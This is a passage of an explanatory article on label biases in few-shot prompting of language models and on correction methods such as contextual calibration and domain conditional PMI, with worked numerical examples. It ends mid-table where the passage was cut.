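Modern context windows can hold hundreds of demonstrations, which seems to reduce the problem in classification. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found that methods for picking good examples, which had helped models with short context windows, gave little or no improvement over random choice in very long prompts. Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, however they were chosen.

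When a task needs step-by-step reasoning, the order of examples can matter more as examples are added. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations, with worked solutions for the reasoning tasks, and tried five random orders of each set. The standard deviation across orders stayed low in classification. It grew with the number of demonstrations in mathematics and in questions about detective stories, both for a model that answers directly and for one trained to reason first.

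For sorting customers' banking questions into categories, demonstrations that resembled the query worked better than ones that did not. For the reasoning tasks, however, the most similar demonstrations gave worse results than the least similar ones or an unselected set. Chung and colleagues suggest that a similar example may lead the model to the wrong method, because problems that look alike can need different methods.

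## Why does the model favour some answers over others?

If a model relied only on the review it had to judge, reversing two demonstrations would not change its answer. Zhao and colleagues examined which answers GPT-3 gave, as well as how many were right, and found that it favoured some answers whatever the query was. They identified three such label biases. Majority label bias favours answers that are frequent in the prompt, recency bias favours answers near its end, and common token bias favours words that are common in pretraining text.

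### Answers that are frequent in the prompt

Four demonstrations, each labelled positive or negative, can form 16 label sequences. Zhao and colleagues tried these sequences on the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights. They tested it on film reviews, half positive and half negative, and recorded how often it answered "Positive". When one class had more demonstrations, the model usually chose that class for far more than half of the reviews.

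The model also repeated answers when it had no fixed list to choose from. LAMA tests factual recall with statements that are missing their last word, such as "Obama was born in". After seeing four completed statements, the model gave one of those four answers 50.2% of the time. One of the four was correct for 24.7% of the questions, so at least a quarter of the model's answers were wrong repeats. "Majority" is a loose name for this bias, because the model can repeat an answer that appears only once.

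A prompt with one demonstration is completely unbalanced because it shows only one class. Zhao and colleagues found that the small model often repeated the class of that example, which they used to explain why one demonstration could give lower accuracy than none. The table gives average accuracy with no demonstrations, then with one.

| Task | Classes | 2.7 billion weights | 175 billion weights |
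|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 44.7 → 33.0 | 43.9 → 62.1 |
| TREC | 6 | 31.0 → 24.3 | 47.4 → 57.7 |
| CB | 3 | 44.6 → 33.8 | 30.4 → 50.9 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 36.0 → 25.9 | 22.0 → 79.3 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 57.2 → 67.3 | 71.6 → 93.3 |
| RTE | 2 | 44.8 → 49.6 | 57.8 → 62.9 |

Zhao and colleagues list SST-2 among the four tasks where accuracy drops, but their results show accuracy rising on SST-2 and dropping on CB. DBPedia's 14 topics are equally common, so a model that always repeated the demonstration's class would score about 7%. The small model scored 25.9%, so it was repeating that class often but not always.

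The largest model improved on all six tasks. A demonstration also shows the model which words to answer with, and for the largest model this benefit evidently outweighed any tendency to repeat.

Later studies disagree about how much an unbalanced prompt matters. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that take images as well as text, on tasks such as judging whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the models' positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations. *Beyond Performance* (2024) covered a wider range of text tasks and found that bias in both base and instruction-tuned models grew noticeably only when more than three-quarters of the demonstrations had the same label.

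*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens when every demonstration has the same label, using six base models with 0.8 billion to 8 billion weights. In the main task, the models read descriptions of animals and answered "dog" or "cat". With balanced demonstrations, Qwen3-8B labelled 86% of the dogs correctly. That share fell to 42% when seven of the eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and to 0% when all eight did. No model scored above 12% with eight identical labels.

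These figures look worse than a normal accuracy score because Liu scored only the descriptions of dogs. A model that always answered "cat" would get 0% on the dog descriptions but 50% on a balanced test. Eight identical labels in the prompt are also reasonable evidence that the answer is always the same.

In one experiment, Liu replaced the labels in the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Four models gave those five words 42% to 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of allowed answers. He also presents the result as evidence against Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, but that account would predict the same result if the models inferred a concept such as "answer with one of the words above".

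If Liu is right, tasks with many classes are especially prone to label bias. Four demonstrations can cover at most four of DBPedia's 14 topics, so the prompt leaves out at least ten.

### Answers near the end of the prompt

The order of the examples can bias the model even when each label appears equally often. When two positive reviews came before two negative ones, the small GPT-3 model heavily favoured "Negative". This preference for the most recent label could even outweigh the majority label. With three positive reviews and then one negative review, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

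The same pattern appeared on LAMA. For each of the four demonstrations, Zhao and colleagues compared how often the model repeated the demonstration's answer with how often that answer was correct. The last column shows the difference in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages of the questions.

| Demonstration | Model gave its answer | Its answer was correct | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
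| First | 20.7 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Second | 19.8 | 11.5 | 8.3 |
| Third | 29.9 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Fourth | 26.8 | 10.7 | 16.1 |

The model repeated the third answer most often, but that answer was also correct most often. It overused the fourth answer the most, giving it two and a half times as often as it was correct. The first column of figures adds up to 97%, almost twice the 50.2% of answers that were repeats. This may be because some demonstrations share an answer, so that one repeat counts for several positions.

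Recency bias can also explain the two-review prompts whose accuracy fell from 88.5% to 51.3% when the order changed, but only together with another bias. Recency bias alone would have harmed both orders equally, and neither class had a majority because each prompt had one review of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that the last demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds of its own label, and that something else in the prompt adds 1 in favour of "Negative". The two effects cancel out if the positive review comes last, but if the negative review comes last, they add up to 2 in favour of "Negative", and the model gives that answer to almost everything.

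Researchers have traced parts of both biases to attention heads. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) attributes majority label bias to the attention that label words receive. A label with fewer demonstrations appears less often in the prompt, so it gets less total attention. When the researchers strengthened the signal from the rarer label, removing a demonstration changed accuracy less.

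*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found attention heads that counteract recency bias in three base models with 3 billion to 4 billion weights. About ninety heads copy labels from demonstrations that match the query, while about two dozen others lower the score of the most recent label. Switching off the second group nearly tripled the correct label's average lead, but it also biased the models towards the most recent label. Recency bias therefore still exists in these models, but the second group largely cancels it.

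### Words that are common in pretraining text

Common token bias comes from the answer words themselves, so it can appear without any demonstrations. On LAMA, GPT-3 often answered with a common name such as "America" when the correct answer was a rare one. In classification, the same bias favours the class with the more common label word. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of a sentiment task with the labels "good" and "atrocious". A model has seen "good" far more often, so it will favour the positive class.

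On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two topics are equally common in the test. Across the 14 label words, GPT-3 tended to predict more common words more often, with a correlation of 0.67 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

The correlation of 0.67 is moderate evidence for common token bias. With only fourteen words, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Zhao and colleagues also measured word frequency with Google Ngrams, which counts words in books, while most of GPT-3's training text came from web pages. Frequency also accounts for less than half of the variation between labels, so something else must matter too.

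Frequency also cannot explain every preference between labels. *Beyond Performance* reports that Llama 2 models showed label bias even in multiple-choice tests, where the labels are interchangeable. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that some open models prefer one label word so strongly that no arrangement of the demonstrations overcomes it.

### Words associated with the subject

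*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts label biases by the part of the prompt that causes them. It groups majority label bias and recency bias together, and adds a bias that Zhao and colleagues had not described.

| Type | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla label bias | The label words | GPT-3 prefers "book" to "artist" |
| Context label bias | The demonstrations and the prompt format | GPT-3 repeats the last label |
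| Domain label bias | The typical vocabulary of the texts | Medical notes make "sick" more likely than "healthy" |

In a hypothetical example, a model labels patients "sick" or "healthy" from written descriptions. Most medical descriptions are about people who are ill, so the model would associate the ordinary vocabulary of these texts with "sick". It might then favour that label even when the patient described is healthy.

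To measure domain label bias, Fei and colleagues gave a model random words in place of a real query. On a dataset of tweets that the model had to label "hate" or "neutral", the open model GPT-J had no preference when the words came from general English. When they came from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. The domain label bias is half the sum of the changes in probability over all labels:

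bias = ½ × sum over labels of |p(label | random English words) − p(label | random words from the dataset)|

If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the bias here is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. A score of 0 means the dataset's vocabulary makes no difference.

Most random samples of words from these tweets probably contain a few hostile words, because the words come from both hateful and neutral tweets, so "hate" could be a sensible answer to them. But GPT-J also labelled most of the real tweets as hate, although the two classes were nearly balanced. Fei and colleagues suggest, as another possible cause, that datasets of this kind may deliberately include harmless texts that look hateful, which would mislead any model that relies on individual words.

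Across 24 datasets, domain label bias was largest in tasks that involve detecting something, such as hate speech, and smallest in tasks that involve judging whether one statement follows from another. It was small for film reviews and much larger for financial statements and poems. GPT-J rarely beat random guessing on the datasets with the most bias. Much of the early work on prompting used film reviews, so it would have revealed little of this problem.

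Larger models and extra demonstrations did not solve the problem either. On three tweet datasets, GPT-3's average macro-F1 score, which counts each class equally, was 51.5 with no demonstrations, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with 16. Performance on tasks of this type also did not improve steadily with size across versions of GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

Changing the label words to "favor" and "against", or to "X" and "Y", removed the bias. The model no longer favoured one class when given random words from the tweets, and GPT-J's uncorrected score improved. But once Fei and colleagues corrected for the bias, "hate" and "neutral" gave the best score of the three pairs. The associations that bias the model towards "hate" apparently also help it recognise hate speech.

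### Labels of different lengths

Multiplying token probabilities puts longer answers at a disadvantage, so Brown and colleagues compared likelihood per token instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that this fix creates a new bias. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 sort Yahoo questions into topics without demonstrations. When they compared the products of the token probabilities, the model chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. When they adjusted for length, it chose "Business & Finance" too often.

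The second error occurs because the later tokens of a label are often easy to predict from the first. After "Business &", the next word is almost certain to be "Finance". The probabilities below are invented. The last column is their geometric mean, which for three tokens is the cube root of their product.

| Label | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
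| Business & Finance | 0.02, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.26 |

The model gives "Health" five times the probability of "Business" as the first word, but adjusting for length puts "Business & Finance" well ahead. The tokens "&" and "Finance" are easy to predict after "Business", so they raise the label's average score per token without adding any evidence about the question.

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the first token of each label, but that token can be ambiguous. "Very positive" and "very negative" both begin with "very", so their scores would be identical. The first token of the TREC label "Abbreviation" is "Ab", which could also be the start of "About".

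Label length also affects which answer the model favours in multiple-choice questions when the model compares the full text of the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that majority label bias and recency bias do not arise in these questions, because each question has its own set of answers. Common token bias and label length bias remain.

### A shift in all the scores

Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases they identified typically combined to produce a simple shift in the model's scores. For example, with one film-review prompt that gave 67% accuracy, the model gave "Positive" a probability above 0.50 for most reviews, including many negative ones. If half of the reviews were negative and every error was a negative review labelled positive, the model mislabelled about two-thirds of the negative reviews.

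Nevertheless, the model separated good reviews from bad ones fairly well, mostly giving positive reviews higher scores than negative ones. But the 0.50 threshold for answering "Positive" was too low. When Zhao and colleagues raised it to 0.68, accuracy rose to 94%.

In log-odds, a threshold of 0.68 is ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 therefore has the same effect as subtracting about 0.75 from every review's log-odds and keeping the threshold at zero. The four reviews below are invented.

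| Review | Probability of "Positive" | Log-odds | After subtracting 0.75 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.45 | Positive |
| Good | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.35 | Positive |
| Poor | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.34 | Negative |
| Very poor | 0.30 | −0.85 | −1.60 | Negative |

Only the answer for the poor review changes, and it is now correct. The shift can be written as a sum:

log-odds of "Positive" = evidence from the review + bias from the prompt and label words

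The second term is the same for every review that uses the same prompt. Reordering the demonstrations changes this term, which moves the best threshold and can change accuracy a lot, even if the model processes each review just as well as before.

Liu found some support for this explanation inside the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. When all the demonstrations had the wrong label, the middle layers' predictions still favoured the correct answer almost every time, but later layers reversed them. Accuracy also fell in the later layers, to 49%, when the demonstrations were balanced, so an unbalanced prompt was not the only cause.

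A shift cannot explain every failure. No threshold helps when the scores of the two classes overlap completely. This may have happened on RTE, where the small GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Liu also found that a 40-point gap remained after calibration when every demonstration had the same label.

The 94% figure is also a best case, because Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold using the labels of the same reviews on which they measured accuracy. This probably inflated the result only slightly, since they chose just one number. The larger problem is that each new prompt needs its own threshold, and a user with only four labelled examples has too few to find it this way.

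## How does contextual calibration correct label bias?

Zhao and colleagues found a way to estimate the right threshold for each prompt without extra labelled examples. They replace the query with a content-free input such as "N/A" and record which label the model scores highest. They then adjust the scores for real queries to cancel that bias. They call the method contextual calibration because the correction depends on the whole prompt.

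### Two meanings of calibration

In machine learning, "calibration" usually means confidence calibration, which makes a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a medical system that predicts a 70% chance that a patient has a disease. The system is well calibrated if about 70% of the patients who get that prediction have the disease.

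Researchers often use the expected calibration error to measure how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In one group of 60, its average confidence is 90% but only 80% are right. In the other group of 40, its average confidence is 60% and 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

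Contextual calibration is a form of label calibration, which removes a model's bias towards certain labels. Zhao and colleagues compare it to adjusting a weighing scale that gives shifted readings, and they distinguish it from confidence calibration, which has a different goal.

The two goals need different corrections. Temperature scaling, a common method for correcting confidence, divides all of the model's scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two labels, this divides the log-odds by the temperature. A label calibration method instead subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds. The table shows both methods applied to two invented reviews, with the resulting probability of "Positive" in brackets.

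| Probability of "Positive" | Log-odds | Divided by 2 | After subtracting 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 (0.75) | 1.72 (0.85) |
| 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.16 (0.54) | −0.16 (0.46) |

Dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign, so both reviews stay positive. This is why temperature scaling does not affect accuracy, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) points out. Subtracting 0.48 from the log-odds, however, changes the second review's label to negative.

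A model can also be accurate but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Wang compares two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy, 83.8% and 83.4%, but one has much better calibrated confidence. A model that gave every film review a 50% probability of being positive would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced test, but it couldn't tell positive reviews from negative ones.

### The method step by step

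Take the prompt with two demonstrations, "Subpar acting" labelled "Negative" and "Beautiful film" labelled "Positive". Contextual calibration has four steps:

1. Put a content-free input in place of the query and leave the format, the demonstrations and their order unchanged. The last line becomes "Input: N/A Sentiment:".
2. Run the model and record the probability of each label word, rescaled so that they sum to one. These are the reference scores. GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative".
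3. For each real query, divide the rescaled probability of each label by its reference score.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

Without bias, GPT-3 would have given each label a 50% probability in step 2. Now suppose it gives a real review a 58% probability of being positive.

| Label | Probability for the review | Probability for "N/A" | Review divided by "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.58 | 0.618 | 0.94 |
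| Negative | 0.42 | 0.382 | 1.10 |

Calibration changes the answer from "Positive" to "Negative". The model gave "Positive" a probability of 58% for the review, lower than the 61.8% it gave for a query with no content, so the review itself counts as evidence against "Positive".

With two labels, the method only moves the threshold. If p is the probability of "Positive", the calibrated answer is "Positive" when

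p / 0.618 > (1 − p) / 0.382

Multiplying out gives 0.382p > 0.618 − 0.618p, which simplifies to p > 0.618. The threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.618, so only reviews with p between 0.5 and 0.618 get a different answer. The method subtracts ln(0.618 / 0.382), or about 0.48, from every review's log-odds.

Changing the threshold does not correct a prompt's label bias if the reference score is a poor estimate of that bias. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, contextual calibration fixed only 16 of 45 cases in which a model gave at least 80% of queries the same label.

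With more than two labels, each pair of labels has its own threshold. On the topic dataset DBPedia, GPT-3 chose "book" far more often than "artist". Suppose it assigns "book" a probability of 0.22 and "artist" 0.02 on the content-free input, and 0.20 and 0.10 on an article. Before calibration, "book" is twice as probable as "artist" for the article. The calibrated scores are 0.20 / 0.22 = 0.91 for "book" and 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 for "artist", so the prediction changes to "artist".

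Contextual calibration takes only one extra forward pass for each content-free input, and the user can reuse the reference scores for every query with the same prompt. If the format, the demonstrations or their order changes, the user must compute new reference scores.

Bayes' rule gives one justification for dividing. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) interprets the average score from content-free inputs as a label's prior probability, meaning how probable the label is before the model has seen the query. By Bayes' rule,

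p(label | query, prompt) = p(query | label, prompt) × p(label | prompt) / p(query | prompt)

Here "prompt" means everything except the query. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by the prior, p(label | prompt), leaves p(query | label, prompt) / p(query | prompt) on the right. The denominator is the same for every label, so the label with the highest ratio is the one that makes the query most probable. The channel method estimates p(query | label, prompt) directly.

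### The general formula

Zhao and colleagues write the correction in a more general form:

q = softmax(Wp + b)

Here p is the list of label probabilities, q is the list of corrected ones, W is a matrix, and b is a list with one number per label. Softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The label with the highest score always gets the highest probability, because softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

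The formula comes from research on confidence calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* calls it matrix scaling when W can be any matrix. In a simpler version, vector scaling, W is diagonal, so each label's new score depends only on its own old score. Zhao and colleagues chose vector scaling because p covers all of GPT-3's roughly 50,000 tokens when the model generates free text, and a full matrix would then have about 2.5 billion entries.

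Developers normally fit W and b to labelled data and apply them to the model's raw scores, before softmax. But OpenAI's service returned only probabilities, and a few-shot user has almost no labelled data. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied W and b to the probabilities, and chose values that would give the content-free input the same score for every label. They set each diagonal entry of W to 1 divided by the corresponding reference score, and set b to zero.

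For the film-review prompt, the diagonal entries are 1 / 0.618 = 1.62 and 1 / 0.382 = 2.62. The content-free input then scores 1 for both labels, which softmax turns into 50% each. The review that started at 58% positive scores 0.94 for positive and 1.10 for negative, which softmax turns into 46% and 54%.

These corrected figures are useful for choosing a label but are poor estimates of confidence. If the model gave a review a 100% probability of being positive, its scores would be 1.62 and 0, which softmax would turn into 83% and 17%. With this prompt, even the clearest review could not get more than 83% for "Positive".

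Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the reference scores instead of dividing by them. In the formula, W becomes the identity matrix, which leaves p unchanged, and b becomes minus the reference scores. With two labels, subtracting and dividing give the same answers. The prediction is "positive" when p − 0.618 > (1 − p) − 0.382, which again simplifies to p > 0.618.

The two versions can differ when there are three or more possible answers. Dividing worked better for classification, and subtracting worked better for tasks in which the model generates its answer, probably because dividing by a very small probability can give a rare token too high a score. Suppose a rare token has a probability of 0.000001 after the content-free input and 0.0001 after the real query, while the correct token rises from 0.05 to 0.60. Dividing gives the rare token the higher score, 100 to 12, whereas subtracting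 gives the correct token the higher score, about 0.55 to 0.0001.

For generated answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, because the rest of the answer was usually predictable from it. For example, once a model has written "american" to begin an airline's name, "airlines" is very likely to follow. For LAMA, a test of factual recall, they made the content-free input by replacing the subject of each statement with "N/A", as in "N/A was born in".

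### How much it helped

Zhao and colleagues tested six classification tasks, LAMA and four information-extraction tasks, such as finding the director's name in a question about a film. They used the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights, except in information extraction, where the larger model had 13 billion. Prompts had zero, one, four or eight demonstrations, and they stopped at eight because longer prompts would have cost too much. For each number above zero, they used five random sets of demonstrations without balancing the labels, and ran the same prompts with and without calibration.

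The table gives average accuracy with four demonstrations, before and after calibration, with the standard deviation across the five sets.

| Task | 2.7 billion weights | 175 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 43.3 ± 8.3 → 71.1 ± 8.5 | 61.0 ± 10.9 → 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| TREC (6 types of question) | 25.8 ± 11.5 → 38.6 ± 13.2 | 60.2 ± 7.6 → 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| CB (3 classes) | 43.5 ± 11.9 → 54.2 ± 4.7 | 45.2 ± 19.4 → 60.7 ± 6.7 |
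| RTE (2 classes) | 44.0 ± 1.4 → 54.5 ± 4.7 | 58.7 ± 11.9 → 60.4 ± 8.1 |
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 59.1 ± 10.2 → 79.9 ± 7.8 | 93.6 ± 3.3 → 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 61.0 ± 12.8 → 66.0 ± 7.5 | 84.6 ± 5.8 → 86.9 ± 4.0 |

Calibration raised accuracy by an average of 14.6 points across the six tasks for the small model and 9.1 for the large one. Of the 48 combinations of task, model and number of demonstrations, calibration raised accuracy in 43, made no difference in one and lowered it in four, by at most 0.8 points.

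Calibration brought little or no gain for the largest model on SST-2, because the model already scored about 94% with four demonstrations and had hardly any bias left to remove. With eight demonstrations, calibration lowered its score slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%.

On RTE, the scores of the two classes probably overlapped too much for a better threshold to help. With calibration, the largest model's accuracy stayed at 57.8% with no demonstrations and fell from 66.2% to 65.5% with eight. The small model's accuracy rose from 44.0%, which is below chance, to 54.5%, slightly above it.

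Calibration sometimes let the small model beat the uncalibrated large one. On AG News without demonstrations, the calibrated 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 63.2%, against 43.9% for the uncalibrated 175-billion-parameter model. Calibration raised the large model's score to 73.9%, so size still helped when both were calibrated.

Calibration also reduced the accuracy lost from adding demonstrations. On TREC, the largest model's uncorrected accuracy fell from 60.2% with four demonstrations to 45.6% with eight, while its calibrated accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 66.9%.

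Zhao and colleagues also report that, in three out of four cases, calibration removed the drop in accuracy between zero demonstrations and one. But in their figures for the small model, the drop disappeared only on DBPedia. It shrank on AG News (from 11.7 points to 3.6) and TREC (from 6.7 to 2.0), and grew on CB (from 10.8 to 17.0).

The evidence that calibration makes results less dependent on the choice of demonstrations comes mainly from the largest GPT-3 model. With one, four or eight demonstrations, the standard deviation across five sets of demonstrations fell in 16 of 18 comparisons for that model but in only 8 of 18 for the smallest. Five sets are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, so the increases in the smallest model's standard deviation, all below 3.5 points, may be partly due to chance.

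Calibration helped much less on tasks with generated answers. With four demonstrations, it added an average of about 2 points on LAMA and the information-extraction tasks, compared with about 12 in classification. The largest gain was in extracting departure dates with one demonstration, where the small model rose from 42.3% to 65.6%. The 13-billion-weight model already scored 97.9% on that task and lost 2.4 points with calibration.

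Calibration also improved GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) in most tests. On CB without demonstrations, however, it reduced accuracy from 44.6% to 17.9%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing. Calibration can therefore make predictions much worse, and a user without labelled data would not notice.

### Figures that do not match

Zhao and colleagues say that calibration improved accuracy by up to 30.0 points, which is the largest GPT-3's gain on AG News without demonstrations (from 43.9% to 73.9%). But some of the gains they report on DBPedia are larger.

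| Model | Demonstrations | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 0 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion weights | 1 | 25.9 | 61.6 | 35.7 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 1 | 33.6 | 69.5 | 35.9 |

The abstract in the 2021 conference proceedings still gives 30.0 as the maximum. Either that maximum excludes DBPedia or some of the DBPedia figures are wrong, so 30 points is the safer number to quote.

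Some results also appear to be copying errors. GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 have identical LAMA results, with the same eight averages and eight standard deviations. Two models of different sizes have identical results for extracting film genres with eight demonstrations. None of this affects the classification results in the main table above, but the smaller differences are weak evidence.

The published code is another reason not to rely on the decimals. According to the *few shot learning* page, where Zhao and Wallace released it, the code now draws different sets of demonstrations from those in the paper, so rerunning it should give slightly different results. The instructions for GPT-2 use 300 test inputs per task. At 60% accuracy, that sample size alone gives a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points.

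### Which content-free input to use

A content-free input can be almost anything unrelated to the task. Zhao and colleagues compared several of them on SST-2 with one demonstration and on AG News with none. The mask marker in the table is a symbol that models such as BERT use for a hidden word. Accuracies are in percent, and the rows are sorted by the SST-2 column.

| Content-free input | SST-2 | AG News |
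|---|---|---|
| None (no calibration) | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| Mask marker | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| Random letters and digits | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| Average of "N/A", mask marker and empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| Random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |

Every input gave better results than no calibration in both tasks, but the gain varied a lot. On SST-2, "the" added 2.6 points and "the man." added 12.9. The gain from "N/A", the standard example, was in the middle.

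For their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", the mask marker and the empty string. On SST-2, the average beat each input alone by at least 4.5 points. This can happen if one input sets the threshold too high on some prompts where another sets it too low, so the errors partly cancel.

They chose this average because it gave the best results on AG News, and then used it for every other dataset. The AG News results therefore benefited from labelled data, although the method is supposed to need none. The benefit was probably small, since "N/A" alone scored within 2 points of the average.

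"Calibrate Before Use" compares contextual calibration with the best possible correction of the same kind, but only on AG News. This "oracle" uses the diagonal matrix W that gives the highest accuracy, found using labelled validation data. With the largest GPT-3, contextual calibration came surprisingly close to the oracle, which suggests that, on this task, a dummy query measures the bias almost as well as labelled data would. The comparison doesn't cover other tasks, and GPT-2's result on CB suggests that the same isn't true of all of them.

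### Results across prompt formats

Contextual calibration also made accuracy less sensitive to the prompt's wording. Zhao and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed and applied the method to their fifteen formats for SST-2. Accuracy varied less across the formats, and both the average accuracy and the accuracy of the worst format rose.

They did the same for three kinds of fact in LAMA, using fifteen wordings for each: where a person was born, where a person died and where an organisation has its headquarters. Calibration also raised average and worst-case accuracy here, but they claimed a smaller spread only for SST-2.

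Zhao and colleagues concluded that calibration reduces the need to search for a good prompt but does not remove it. This is expected from the formula, because a new threshold corrects the bias when a format pushes all the answers towards one label, but does not help when a format makes the task harder for the model to recognise.

### Should an empty input get equal scores?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that contextual calibration assumes an unbiased model would give every label the same score for a content-free input. This assumption is reasonable for SST-2 and DBPedia, where the classes are equally common.

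Contextual calibration is less reasonable when some classes are rare. Suppose a company sorts messages into "normal" and "urgent", and 80% of them are normal. The demonstrations reflect this, and the model gives "normal" a probability of 0.8 for the input "N/A", which is correct when nothing is known about a message. For a real message, the model gives "normal" 0.7 and "urgent" 0.3. The calibrated scores are 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.88 and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, so the answer becomes "urgent". If the model's original probabilities were accurate, that answer would be wrong 70% of the time.

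In terms of Bayes' rule, dividing by the prior treats all classes as equally common. A user who knows the real proportions could multiply the calibrated scores by them. Here that gives 0.88 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7 and 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, restoring the original answer. If the model's bias had come from something irrelevant, such as the last label in the prompt, multiplying would replace that bias with the true proportions.

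The method also assumes that the model has the same bias on "N/A" as on real queries. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found cases where this assumption fails. They tested the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on balanced sets of questions. Contextual calibration raised scores by 6.6 to 11.8 points on questions with two or three possible answers, but lowered them by 9.5 to 14.0 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options.

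Before calibration, the model's answers on the social science part of MMLU were spread almost evenly over the four options. Their distance from an even spread was 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, and calibration increased it to 0.386. The bias measured with an empty question evidently did not appear on real questions, so correcting for it created a bias.

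## What should a label's score be compared with?

"N/A" can be a poor reference, as it was for Llama 3.1 on MMLU. Other researchers have compared a label's score with something else, and most of their methods fit one formula:

score(label) = ln p(label | query, prompt) − r(label)

Here "prompt" again means everything except the query. The last term, r(label), is the label's reference score, now written as a logarithm. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so contextual calibration uses r(label) = ln p(label | "N/A", prompt). Ordinary scoring uses r(label) = 0. With two labels, the difference between their reference scores is the amount the method subtracts from every query's log-odds.

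### The answer after a bare "Answer:"

Brown and colleagues had already used a comparison of this kind for GPT-3 on ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in China. Their reference score was

r(answer) = ln p(answer | "Answer:")

The cue contains no question or demonstrations, so this reference can correct common token bias but not biases from demonstrations. Those biases do not arise on these tests.

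The method needs no extra data. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) report in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that it raised GPT-3's development scores on only 5 of 17 datasets. Those five are probably the same three tests, since ARC and RACE each have two parts.

### Competition between synonyms

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave one reason why the most probable answer can be the wrong one. One of their examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model spreads its probability over everything it could write, so "Bathtub" takes probability that would otherwise go to "Whirlpool bath", even though "Bathtub" is not an option. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition.

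Their correction, domain conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more probable the question makes an answer:

r(answer) = ln p(answer | domain premise)

The domain premise is a short text that indicates the kind of answer but leaves out the question. It is usually the end of the prompt, such as "? the answer is:" or, for a question about causes, "because". Holtzman and colleagues first considered using the answer's probability with no text before it, but those estimates varied widely. The probabilities below are invented.

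| Option | After the question | After "? the answer is:" | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | 400 |
| Puddle | 0.0020 | 0.0001 | 20 |

"Puddle" is five times as probable after the question, but the question raises the probability of "Whirlpool bath" far more, so PMI selects "Whirlpool bath". The method requires no data beyond the premise, which the user writes. It treats all the options as equally likely to be correct before the model reads the question, which is reasonable for most exam questions.

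Holtzman and colleagues tested the method without demonstrations on 16 test sets, using four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3. With the largest GPT-3, the method gave the best or joint best accuracy on ten of the 16. The table shows some of these results in percent, including three where the method did not help.

| Test | Highest probability | Highest likelihood per token | Domain conditional PMI |
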